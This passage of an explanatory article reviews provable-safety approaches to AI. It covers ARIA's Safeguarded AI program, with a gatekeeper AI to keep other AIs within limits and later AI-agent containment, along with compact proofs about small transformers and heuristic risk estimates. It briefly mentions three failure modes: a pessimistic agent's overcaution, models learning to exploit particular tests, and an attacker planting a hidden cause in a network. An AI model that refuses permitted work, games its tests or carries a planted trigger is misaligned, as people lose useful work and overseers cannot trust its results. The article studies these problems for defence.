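Their theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. E could be the first cure for a disease, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor. The agent can still improve on familiar behavior. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution among the problems they have yet to solve.

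Competing developers may also prefer more capable systems without guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) estimated when it would be rational for rival developers to agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model, agreeing is rational if the safe approach can make unrestricted AI safe to use within 15 years and, in the meantime, delivers more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions.

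### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple wrote this as the plan for a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. The plan was to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. One strand aimed to train a controller for a complex system, such as an electricity grid. The controller would have proven safety bounds and perform better than controllers without them. Success would have been direct evidence that guarantees are compatible with greater capability.

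ARIA canceled that strand before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop. Nobody ran the experiment, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the approach would have failed.

In May 2026, the program's new director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves £18 million from training AI models to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the program now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. The program is due to end in late 2027.

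According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program is spending £22 million of its £59 million budget on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. This change favors problems where proofs already work, because specifying what software should do is usually easier than defining harm in the open world. Ammann points to an earlier US program in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

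### What cheap proofs change

AI has greatly reduced the labor that made formal verification expensive. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write code together with a machine-checked proof in 82% of attempts in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, all programming languages. Those figures date from November 2025, so current models can probably do better.

When proofs take little effort to produce, people can verify software that would have taken too much work to verify by hand. Such proofs can also improve AI training, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to exploit those particular tests. Dalrymple therefore expects AI companies to use ARIA's tools to train models in formal reasoning.

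Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model accurate or a definition of harm correct. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must check these carefully. AI can help by suggesting counterexamples and missing cases, but no proof checker can confirm that a specification matches what people want.

### Compact proofs about small transformers

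Researchers could try to understand the network and prove facts about the algorithm it has learned, instead of modeling the world. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest number in a short list. They proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy, using different amounts of knowledge about how the models work.

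The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, for example, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. If researchers know that the model mostly compares numbers in pairs, they may need to check only 64², or 4,096, pairs and then bound whatever the pairs leave out. This proof is much shorter, but its bound is looser if the pairwise explanation misses something important.

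Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the model made shorter proofs possible and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations of neural networks. A good explanation should produce a short proof with a tight bound.

The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A sound proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which would give a total error of up to 100. If the terms were independent and spread evenly over that range, the total error would typically be about 0.6. A proof that could tolerate an error of 5 would therefore fail, although the real error would almost certainly be much smaller.

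These models were also much simpler than language models and lacked the other layers that ordinary transformers have. One part of the proof still required a lot of computation. Sound bounds on GPT-2 so far cover only parts of the model.

### Estimates without a guarantee

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the leftover errors instead of bounding their worst-case effect. The Alignment Research Center goes further and looks for ways to estimate a network's behavior from its structure, treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are related. Unlike a valid proof, such *heuristic estimates* can change when someone finds new structure.

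Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions inside a network occur together, and each occurs in one case in 1,000. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion, far too low to measure by ordinary testing. Without information about how the conditions are related, the best sound upper bound is one in 1,000, because they might always occur together. The estimate that assumes independence is a million times lower than the bound, and much more useful if that assumption is right.

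If one hidden cause triggers all three conditions, however, the estimate is a million times too low. An attacker could build such a cause into the network, and training could produce one by accident. A developer who relies on the estimate therefore needs good reason to believe the method would have found any important relationship between the conditions.

The two approaches overlap. Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA already went "beyond sound bounds" to include estimates that become correct only with unlimited computation, as long as the method also searches for bad cases. A developer could use proofs for small, easily specified components and estimates for networks too large to verify. But a low estimated risk of catastrophe would then be only as reliable as the estimator, and the Alignment Research Center has not yet built one that works for large models.
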